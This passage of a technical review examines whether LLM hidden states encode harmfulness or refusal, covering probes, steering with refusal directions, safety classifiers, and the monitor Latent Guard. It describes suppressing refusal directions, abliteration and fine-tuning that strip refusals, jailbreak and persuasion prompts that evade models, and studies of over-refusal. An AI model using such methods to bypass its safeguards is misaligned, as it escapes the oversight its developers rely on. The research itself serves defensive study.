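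Length is one candidate. These probes used max-pooling, and a longer request gives every coordinate more chances to reach a high value, so any difference in length between two datasets can affect the whole vector. Even a randomly chosen direction had an average AUROC of 0.64 across the twelve models, and 0.74 in one of them. (For directions fitted without labels, Llorente-Saguer chose the sign that scored better, which inflates these numbers somewhat.)

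On the four instruction-tuned models, reading the last template token instead raised the mean AUROC to 0.993 and the share of harmful requests caught to 91%, although the direction found there is very different. Model size made less difference. In Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, difference-in-means had AUROCs between 0.979 and 0.995 and caught 72% to 91% of harmful requests. These models all belong to one family, and even the largest is small. All the requests were single, undisguised English messages.

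### Comparison with dedicated safety classifiers

A developer who wants to detect harmful requests can also run a separate language model trained for the job. Llorente-Saguer tested three of these on the same evaluation set, along with Latent Guard, the probe that Zhao and colleagues built:

| Detector | Input | AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | Text | 0.998 | 99.6% |
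| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | Text | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe (mean of 12 models) | Hidden states | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | Hidden states | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | Text | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The two best text classifiers clearly outperformed the probe. ShieldGemma did badly mainly because of XSTest. Against Alpaca it caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests, depending on their source, but against XSTest only 15% to 31%.

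The probe's advantage is speed. If a model is already processing the request, the probe adds about 4 milliseconds, whereas the three text classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds even on a faster graphics card. The probe used activations from models of about a billion parameters, so the comparison does not show how well a probe on a larger model would do.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared the two approaches on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their task was different, because the detectors judged the model's responses together with the requests, but the text monitors again did better than the probes. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs from 0.965 to 0.982, and two text monitors had 0.995 and 0.996. One of the monitors was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same dataset as the probes, so better training data cannot explain its lead. Guan and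 colleagues set each detector's threshold on separate calibration data to give a 1% false alarm rate. On the test data, the probe with the highest AUROC flagged 3.9% of safe responses and 90% of harmful ones, while the fine-tuned monitor flagged 0.2% of safe responses and 93% of harmful ones.

These comparisons suggest that a probe can work as a first filter that needs little compute. They also weaken a common argument for probes, that hidden states contain signs of harm missing from the text, because on these benchmarks the text was enough to identify harmful requests.

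### One direction or many

Fraud, racial hatred and bomb-making are all harmful but otherwise have little in common. A model might represent each separately, or it might have a general direction for harm.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts of its kind and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. The probes read the output of the attention step, which gave slightly better results than the residual stream. The team then stacked the 55 probe directions and computed how many dimensions they occupy. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. This looks like good evidence for a general harm direction.

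But the design would tend to produce a dominant direction anyway. Suppose each probe's direction is roughly the average hidden state for its kind of harm, m_k, minus the average for Alpaca, s. Writing m̄ for the average over all 55 kinds gives

w_k ≈ m_k − s = (m̄ − s) + (m_k − m̄)

The first bracket is the same for every probe and contains everything that distinguishes the harmful dataset from Alpaca, including style and format as well as harmfulness. If it is much longer than the second bracket, one direction will dominate, whatever it represents. Probes for 55 kinds of cooking question, each compared with Alpaca, might well show the same pattern.

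Ten prompts per kind is also very few for hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. Llorente-Saguer's difference-in-means probes kept improving until they had about 50 examples per class, even though that method estimates only one direction.

Shah and colleagues report a mean test accuracy of 0.90, but they set aside only 10% of the data for testing. If each data point were a whole prompt, each probe would have had two test prompts and could only have scored 0, 50 or 100%. Since they trained on the hidden states of all tokens, they presumably scored individual tokens too. If so, unless they kept each prompt's tokens together when splitting the data, the test tokens came from prompts that were partly in the training set.

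The probes did much worse on new data. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 probes into one detector that used the highest probe score, and tested it on 100 HarmBench prompts and 100 school maths problems. Mean accuracy was 0.65, even though school maths problems look very different from HarmBench prompts.

The individual probes show little sign of having learned their own kinds of harm. When Shah and colleagues grouped the probes' directions by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader harm categories no better than chance (a mean adjusted Rand index of 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). They also listed the ten highest-scoring words for each of several probes. The weapons list at one layer and the data theft list at another shared nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". The probes also gave high scores to a chef's "cooking weapons" and to a "threat"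 of thunderstorms.

Steering Llama away from the dominant direction raised the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench from 89% to as much as 100%. This suggests that the direction is relevant to the model's behaviour, but does not show that it represents harm in general. The 55 probes support only the claim that prompts from this harmful dataset differ from Alpaca prompts in some shared way.

Another way to count directions is to remove one and see whether a new probe still works. The two studies that did this seem to contradict each other. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and retrained, and mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. They took this as a sign that each kind of harm needs more than one direction. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference-in-means direction from max-pooled states and refitted, and the mean AUROC over four models fell to 0.598, which the paper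 took as a sign that the harm signal is concentrated in one direction.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of direction to remove. Removing the difference-in-means direction makes the average hidden states of the two classes identical in the fitting data, so a refitted linear probe has very little signal to use, however the model represents harm. Removing a trained classifier's direction does not make the averages identical. In the earlier example with correlated coordinates, the class means differed by (1, 0) and logistic regression found the direction (1, −0.8). Removing that direction leaves the means differing by about (0.39, 0.49), which a new probe can use. So neither experiment reliably counts the directions a model uses for harm.

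Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, fitted a new direction for every domain and language, although they claim a single direction in their title. They used 250 safe and 250 unsafe examples for each English domain. With logistic regression on Llama-3.2-3B, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.99 for finance, 0.98 for law, about 0.80 to 0.83 for social media, and 0.75 for ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech. The ToxiGen score is weak, since labelling everything toxic would give an F1 of 0.67 on a test set that is half toxic.

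Ermellino and colleagues found that one direction per domain is often enough. They did not test whether the finance direction also works on law, as a general direction for unsafe content would have to. BERT, an early word-prediction model with no training in refusing requests or holding a conversation, did nearly as well on finance, with an F1 of about 0.95. Unsafe finance prompts may be easy to recognise from their vocabulary, but the study did not include a word-counting baseline, which could have settled this.

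The probes beat several dedicated safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. However, each probe was trained on 500 examples from the dataset it was tested on, labelled under that dataset's policies, while the classifiers were used as published.

Ermellino and colleagues also describe a "causal validation" of their direction. They subtracted it from the hidden states of unsafe prompts, gave the result back to the same probe, and found that nearly all the prompts now counted as safe. This had to happen. Subtracting α times the unit vector ŵ = w/‖w‖ from a hidden state x changes the score to

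w · (x − αŵ) + b = (w · x + b) − α‖w‖

so a large enough α makes any prompt "safe". A random direction is nearly perpendicular to w in a space with this many dimensions, so subtracting it changes little. The model's own output played no part in the test. *Representation Engineering* had shown why it should. For the concept of utility, roughly how good a situation is for the person in it, the logistic regression direction classified best of all the methods tried, yet steering with it barely changed what the model wrote.

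### What separates the classes

A high AUROC shows that two collections of requests differ along some direction in the model's hidden states. If the same direction also separates held-out collections, the difference is not specific to the training sources. Harmfulness would produce this result, but other differences between the collections usually could too.

Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation, which alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. Testing on the withheld benchmarks would have exposed this shortcut, because none of the HarmBench or JailbreakBench requests ended in punctuation. These benchmarks are less useful for exposing cues that harmful benchmarks share, especially since they borrow from one another. Llorente-Saguer's only text baseline was perplexity, which measures how improbable a passage is under a model. Its AUROC was at most 0.67, but perplexity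 largely ignores which words a request contains, so a probe that beats it could still be a vocabulary detector.

Zhou and colleagues report a similar problem in an appendix. They trained the same classifiers on only their harmless questions, 250 written by GPT-4 and 250 by Claude 3 Opus, to tell which model had written each one. Accuracy averaged about 95% across layers, even though the topics were very similar. Claude's questions were longer, averaging 13.9 tokens against 9.8 for GPT-4's, and Zhou and colleagues could not say whether length explained the result. In their main experiment, every harmful question came from a published benchmark and every harmless one from GPT-4 or Claude, so the classifiers could have exceeded 95% accuracy by recognising the source rather than any ethical concept. A control with shuffled labels gave accuracies near 50% for most models, but like other control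 tasks it could only rule out memorisation.

Tsatsos tested probes on the full XSTest, where the same alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. Their advantage was smaller on a second benchmark.

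## Intervention experiments on refusal

The classification tests show that hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests, but not that this difference makes the model refuse. Steering can test that by running the model twice with the same request and weights, once normally and once with a direction added to its hidden states. If the model answers in the first run and refuses in the second, adding the direction caused the refusal.

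As with deletion, a random vector of the same length controls for general damage, and the steered replies should still make sense. Passing these checks shows that the vector changes refusal, but not which concept it represents.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the standard experiment in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded hidden states on 128 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar collections, and on 128 harmless requests from Alpaca. They then computed the difference-in-means vector r = μ − ν at every layer and post-instruction token, where μ is the average hidden state for harmful requests and ν is the average for harmless ones. A model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens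 would give 160 candidate vectors.

They then tested the candidate vectors on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests, and chose one vector per model by its effect on behaviour. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests, suppressing it had to make the model refuse harmful ones less often, and the model's behaviour otherwise had to change little. They did not consider how well each candidate separated harmful from harmless requests.

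To steer a model towards refusal, Arditi and colleagues replaced each hidden state x at the chosen layer with

x′ = x + r

at all token positions. They kept r at its original length instead of rescaling it to one. At the token and layer where they had computed r, the average harmless state therefore moves to ν + (μ − ν) = μ, which is the average harmful state. Later layers then work from a state that resembles, on average, the state for a harmful request, although the words of the request have not changed.

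Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector while models answered 100 harmless Alpaca requests, counting a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The models rarely refused these requests normally, but they did so once the vector was added. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally listed benefits such as improved flexibility and strength and reduced back pain. With the vector added, it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and might strain the body. This reply is fluent and on topic, so the vector had not broken the model. Suppressing the same direction reduces refusal of harmful requests.

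### Harm or refusal

Arditi and colleagues call this vector the refusal direction, but they built it from harmful and harmless requests, not from refused and answered ones. Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so the two averages can differ because the model represents the harmful requests as harmful, because it is about to refuse them, or because AdvBench-style commands differ from Alpaca instructions in other ways.

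Choosing the vector by its behavioural effect leaves its meaning ambiguous. A vector meaning "decline this request" would pass the selection test, but so would one meaning "this request is harmful", because a safety-trained model refuses requests it represents as harmful.

The yoga reply fits both readings. The vector may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, which led it to refuse. Or the vector may have caused the refusal directly, and the model then wrote the kind of justification that usually follows one. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning.

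*ALTSTEER* used only harmful requests, subtracting the average hidden state for those the model answered from the average for those it refused. This helps because both groups are labeled "harmful", so the label no longer separates them. However, a model is probably more likely to answer a harmful request that sounds mild, so it probably still represents the refused requests as more harmful on average.

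### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether other directions control refusal too. They started from a random direction and used gradient descent to improve it in small steps until it had the effects on refusal that Arditi and colleagues had selected for. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, adding this trained direction was more effective at making the models refuse harmless requests than adding the difference-in-means direction, which is computed by averaging hidden states.

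They then searched for whole regions of directions that work. Each region has the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. Such a region is a cone, and in two dimensions it is a quarter of a plane. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting b₁ would push the model away from refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They evaluated each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest of these directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped after four dimensions.

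A model can have a cone of directions that all induce refusal even if it has only one refusal mechanism. For example, a model with two coordinates might refuse whenever the first exceeds 1. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, but adding twice either one to a harmless request at (0, 0) raises the first coordinate to 1.42, so the model refuses. It also refuses for every direction between them at the same strength, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone even though the model uses only one coordinate to decide.

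The test for the real cones was harder because suppressing each direction also had to reduce refusal. This is difficult for a direction that only partly overlaps with the one that matters for refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Suppressing one changed how strongly later layers expressed the other, because those layers combine coordinates non-linearly.

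They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if suppressing either one leaves the hidden states' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions that affect refusal came close to meeting this criterion. Suppressing more of them together had a larger effect, at least in the small Gemma 2 model. This result is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are.

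The main weakness is that Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions to produce the same target replies, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. This training rewards any direction that produces those replies, even through a mechanism the model does not normally use. They did find that the input can affect at least one of the independent directions, since adding text to a prompt could change how strongly the model expressed it.

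### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A user may ask for something the model cannot do, leave out necessary information, or treat the model as if it had a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. They computed each direction from 32 prompts that called for that kind of response and 32 benign prompts.

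In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled directions for missing information or abilities.

The behavioural effects were much more alike. Joad and colleagues steered three models on 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 benign ones, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The table gives the percentage refused after steering, first for prompts that called for refusal and then for benign prompts, with six of the 11 directions:

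| Direction computed from | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (WildGuardMix dataset) | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Requests for professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Questions with no determinate answer | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
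| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Almost every direction made the models refuse more prompts of every kind, and none made them noticeably better at distinguishing which prompts to refuse. At these strengths the models refused nearly all prompts, which left little room for the directions to differ in effect. The results at lower strengths are more informative, and Joad and colleagues report that refusal and over-refusal rose together there too, somewhat more slowly for the non-safety directions. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception, leaving both rates roughly unchanged in Qwen.

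The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones probably also depends on the direction used. On XSTest, at any given level of over-refusal, the model refused more harmful requests with Wollschläger and colleagues' trained direction than with the difference-in-means direction.

The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. When used for steering, the "treats the model as human" direction produced replies about not being human, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

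To explain this pattern, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states into features. For each kind of refusal, they picked the ten features that were active much more often on refused prompts than on benign prompts the model answered. A few features recurred across the 11 kinds, but many others appeared in only one or a few, such as features associated with legal disclaimers. Steering with the average direction of ten such features again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while random sets of features had much weaker effects.

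A simple calculation shows how a shared core could produce both findings. Suppose the direction for each kind of refusal is

rᵢ = s + uᵢ

where s is the shared part, uᵢ is specific to kind i, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. If the specific parts all have the same length, the cosine similarity of any two directions is

‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖u‖²)

Suppose each refusal direction rᵢ is the sum of a shared part s and a specific part uᵢ, and that all these parts are orthogonal to one another. If the shared and specific parts are equally long, the cosine similarity between any two directions is 0.5, the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues observed. Adding any rᵢ also adds s. If s drives refusal and uᵢ affects only the wording, adding any of the 11 directions will make the model refuse, but the wording will differ.

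The study design may account for part of s. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts, so anything peculiar to that pool appears in all ten. Alpaca's peculiarities could have appeared in Shah and colleagues' 55 harm probes in the same way. It is also unclear what the core represents. A language model labelled the features, and it described several shared ones as being about harm on one dataset and about missing abilities on another. Those features could represent declining requests in general, or the labels could be unreliable.

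### Refusals without a harmful request

Two studies suggest that the direction found by Arditi and colleagues does not represent every kind of refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to refuse every request, then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Suppressing directions computed from harmful and harmless requests clearly reduced refusal of harmful requests but had little effect on these instructed refusals. Joad and colleagues likewise found that suppressing a safety direction left many non-safety refusals in place.

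These results are evidence against the direction being a general command to refuse. It could still represent either harm itself or a kind of refusal that only harm triggers. A model told to refuse everything may also be following that instruction without entering the state that precedes an ordinary refusal.

Wang and colleagues also found that one direction was enough to reliably control refusal of harmful requests, and that using up to five brought little improvement. No particular direction was required, since all three extraction methods gave effective directions in Qwen and two did in Llama. Even five directions were not enough to reliably control refusal in general. This difference is harder to interpret because they computed the directions for general refusal from the ends of replies and those for refusal of harmful requests from the ends of requests.

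Over-refusal may also differ from justified refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. Starting from the benign prompts the model answered, they computed one direction to the benign prompts it wrongly refused and another to the harmful prompts it refused. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 at layer 17, and the over-refusal direction varied from task to task.

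Maskey and colleagues conclude that no single direction can correct over-refusal. This is plausible as a practical claim, but the difference between their two directions does not show that the model has two kinds of refusal. One direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the other from comparing harmless requests with each other. As in the calculation above, the directions would differ even if both contained exactly the same refusal component.

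### Persona and training

The effect of a direction also depends on the rest of the model's state. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered two chat models towards a compliant persona, a character that does what users ask. The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, yet it strongly influenced whether the models refused. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts in late layers, after the model has computed the refusal signal, and determines whether that signal reaches the output. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that a reasoning model's refusals depended on its written reasoning as well as its hidden states.

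*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows that the effect of adding a direction can depend on context. When a model was instructed to play an evil character, adding one direction raised a judge's rating of how evil its replies were from 3.14 to 4.9. With the ordinary assistant persona, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every strength tested. The direction appears to amplify whichever persona is active, though an experimenter who had tried only the evil persona might have called it an "evil direction".

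How a model is trained to refuse also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse, using three methods on each. The first method trained the model to imitate good replies, the second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They then computed a refusal direction for each resulting model from the same harmful and harmless prompts.

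In all three base models, imitation and preference training produced refusal directions that were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. Preference training used a different set of prompts, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the training method. It still shows that two models can start from the same weights, both learn to refuse, and end up with different refusal directions.

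The side effects of steering also differed greatly between models. Gemma's accuracy on exam questions hardly changed when Nguyen and colleagues added its refusal direction, but the accuracy of the Llama model trained by imitation fell from 35.5% to 0% at a steering strength of 10. Guessing on these four-option questions would give about 25%, so at 0% the model was no longer choosing answers. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between the parts of Llama that handle safety and those that handle knowledge, though refusing the exam questions would also produce a score of zero. When a model is this disrupted, a drop in harmful replies would be weak evidence that the direction represents refusal.

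### One effect, many possible vectors

A model may decline a request because it looks dangerous, is impossible to carry out or lacks essential information. Several internal representations can therefore lead to refusal, and steering any of them would increase it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal vectors obtained by different methods converged on similar pathways inside the model, and that about 10% of the model's internal connections were enough to reproduce their effects.

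One direction is enough to change how often a model refuses harmful requests, so the single-direction claim is fairly well supported as a claim about control. It is much weaker as a claim about representation, because 11 vectors with the same effect could reflect either 11 representations that feed one decision or one representation mixed with 11 kinds of irrelevant variation.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why behaviour cannot single out one vector. For a small steering strength α, adding a vector v to a hidden state changes the model's output scores by approximately

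αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output score responds to each coordinate of the hidden state. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. For example, if later layers ignore the second of two coordinates, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) have identical effects although they point 79° apart.

The proof assumes that such a v₀ exists, and J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore also tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness but not refusal, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and measured how much the trait changed in the model's text. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and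 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

In a separate test, however, perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector shifted the model's scores for the next word by 54% to 105% as much as steering did. The experiments therefore support only the claim that many vectors have about the same effect on one measured trait, not that they have identical effects on everything the model does.

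An experiment that measures only how often a model refuses cannot distinguish a harmfulness vector from a refusal vector, or either of them from a mixture that includes the style of the training prompts. To tell them apart, researchers also need to measure a second behaviour that harmfulness and refusal should affect differently, as Zhao and colleagues did with a separate harmfulness direction.

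## Experiments that separate harmfulness from refusal

Most experiments on refusal compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so harmfulness and refusal always occur together in the data. Zhao and colleagues separated them in two ways. They collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and they devised a question to which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. They tested chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

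### Requests that the model handles wrongly

When Zhao and colleagues removed the chat template tokens that follow the instruction, the models refused harmful requests much less often. They inferred that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, so they compared hidden states at the last instruction token with those at the last template token. The drop in refusals may also have occurred because a chat model without its full template is outside the format in which it learned to refuse.

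They sorted plain requests, without any jailbreak text, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Two groups show the intended behaviour, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, and the averages of these groups served as reference points. The two groups of mistakes were the test cases. One of their measures of closeness was

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

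where μ₁ is the average hidden state for refused harmful requests, μ₂ is the average for answered harmless ones, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means that h is closer to the refused harmful group. Cosine similarity is a dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so s(h) has the same sign as

h · (μ₁/‖μ₁‖ − μ₂/‖μ₂‖)

At a single layer, then, this is a linear probe with its threshold at zero. Its reference groups can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal, but the mistakes can:

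| Test case | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Hidden states at the last instruction token tend to reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token tend to reflect whether the model refuses. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, yet their hidden states at the last instruction token were closer to those of ordinary harmless requests than to those of harmful ones. This is some evidence against the idea that the hidden states there reflect only alarming words.

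Zhao and colleagues point out that the hidden states at the second position might still represent harmfulness if the model misjudged these particular requests. A model that wrongly represents a harmless request as harmful would place it near the harmful group and also refuse it. The pattern is also expected because the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last template token, so the hidden state there has to differ between a reply that begins "Sorry" and one that begins "Sure", whatever else it contains.

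Zhao and colleagues also examined tokens near the first position, which in Llama 2 meant every post-instruction token and the last three tokens of the request. Both kinds of mistake fell in the right group in all models only at the last instruction token. This is surprising because in "How can I kill a person?" the question mark adds very little to what the model already has by the word "person". If the harmfulness signal is clear only at the final token, the identity of that token may be part of the explanation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found a confound of this kind in 71 of 75 training runs, where the token that ended a request explained the request's score along a harm direction read at that position.

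Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction, taken at the last instruction token, varied more across categories of risk than the refusal direction did. This makes sense if the harmfulness direction represents what is wrong with a request and the refusal direction represents the act of declining, which is much the same for fraud and bomb-making. It would also make sense if the last instruction token simply carried more information about the topic.

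The two scores also differed on jailbroken prompts. The refusal score was negative overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. In those cases the models seem to have represented the prompts as harmful and complied anyway, as *Representation Engineering* had argued for Vicuna. The evidence here is better because it includes a separate refusal score, which changed while the harmfulness score did not.

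### The reply inversion test

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states makes all three models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but nearly perpendicular vectors can still act through the same mechanism. To test whether these two do, the researchers needed a situation in which a vector for "this is harmful" and a vector for "refuse" would have different effects.

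Their solution was to ask about the request instead of making it. The prompt describes what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is a typical opening for a helpful reply and "No" is a refusing sort of word, so the usual connection is reversed: the model has to use the compliant word when the request is harmful. Their two examples show the pattern:

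| Steering | Making a cake | Making a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Refusal direction added | No | No |
| Harmfulness direction added (cake) or subtracted (bomb) | Certainly | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction reversed the model's answer about harmless requests. Adding the refusal direction generally did not.

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb example is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely, but it changed the answer to "No". A vector that normally makes the model refuse is very unlikely to have made it represent bomb-making as harmless. The vector more likely pushes the model directly towards words used to refuse.

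The harmfulness direction's effects are harder to explain as promoting particular words. It produces refusals on ordinary harmless requests but "Certainly" in the inversion test. Promoting either refusing or agreeing words would explain only one of these results, while a change in how the model represents the request explains both.

The yoga refusal described earlier could have come from a representation of harm or from a direct push to refuse. The inversion test favours a direct push, because Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from post-instruction tokens, as Zhao and colleagues did for their refusal direction. This evidence is not conclusive, because the models and the exact vectors differ.

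A vector can be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it, which would explain why suppressing such vectors had little effect on models told to refuse everything.

jamies, a reader of the summary that Zhao and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong, raised an objection to the word "refusal". In the ordinary steering experiment, a refusal is a reply that contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry". In the inversion test, the plotted "refusal rate" appeared to be the share of "No" answers. But a model that answers "No" to a question about harm has answered the question. A real refusal would be to decline to answer it. On this view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal when it had the chance, which would undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

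Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the rate in the inversion test is the share of "No" answers. They replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for a vector that elicits words that express refusal, and that which words do so depends on the context. The prompt told the model to choose between two words, and "No" was the one that expressed refusal. They would expect mixed results without that restriction, with the model sometimes declining and sometimes answering something like "No".

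That reply implies that the refusal direction is something shallower than a decision to decline, and it leaves open whether the vector promotes refusal or just negation. A control with an unrelated question would help. If the vector makes the model answer "No" rather than "Certainly" when asked whether Paris is in France, its effect is closer to general negation. The objection is much weaker against the harmfulness direction, because the two vectors still push the answer about the cake in different directions.

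The test distinguishes a direction that represents some property of the request from one that pushes the model towards a kind of reply, but it cannot show that the property is harmfulness. The harmfulness direction may still partly represent alarming vocabulary or a blunt style, and adding either could also lead a model to answer that a cake might cause harm.

### Latent Guard

If a model represents harm even when it fails to refuse, a monitor can use that representation to intervene. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its hidden state at the last instruction token is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model's training, compared with 17.8% for the text classifier Llama Guard 3.

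Because the persuasion prompts are all harmful, a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Latent Guard does not flag everything, since it also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Neither result shows how often it would flag harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

The ranking reverses when the false positive rate is fixed. In the comparison by Llorente-Saguer described earlier, Latent Guard caught 57.6% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, far fewer than Llama Guard 3. The 57.6% is close to the 55% that the bell-curve formula predicts from Latent Guard's AUROC of 0.959.

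The two tests used very different requests. Llorente-Saguer used undisguised requests, which suit a classifier trained on such text. Zhao and colleagues used prompts that had already got past the model, and many of those hide the harm in an argument or a story. So Latent Guard may well catch some disguised requests that Llama Guard 3 misses, but it is not the better detector in general.

A later test casts doubt on whether Latent Guard works where refusal fails, which is its main attraction. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rebuilt Latent Guard on Gemma-4-31B, a much larger Google model. Latent Guard caught a far smaller share of the harmful requests that the model answered than of those it refused. The answered requests had harmfulness scores above the average for benign prompts but well below those of the refused requests.

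This is compatible with the four-group result, because an answered harmful request can be closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one and still fall short of a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at 1%. But it suggests that models answer harmful requests for more than one reason. Some of these failures may occur because the model represents the harm but doesn't act on it, which is the case Latent Guard is designed to catch. Others probably occur because the model represents the harm only weakly, so a monitor that reads this representation would also perform poorly on those requests.

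### Models that no longer refuse

Another test is to run a harmfulness probe on an abliterated model, one whose ability to refuse has been removed. If the probe actually detects refusal, it should fail. Llorente-Saguer's probes did not fail on abliterated models. According to the paper's summary, their AUROC differed by at most 0.003 from that on the instruction-tuned counterparts, although the largest gap in the paper's individual scores is slightly bigger. The best method's AUROC varied by at most 0.013 across base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of the same model.

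Similarly, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal hardly changed. This matters because anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals, and a probe that depended on those refusals would then stop working.

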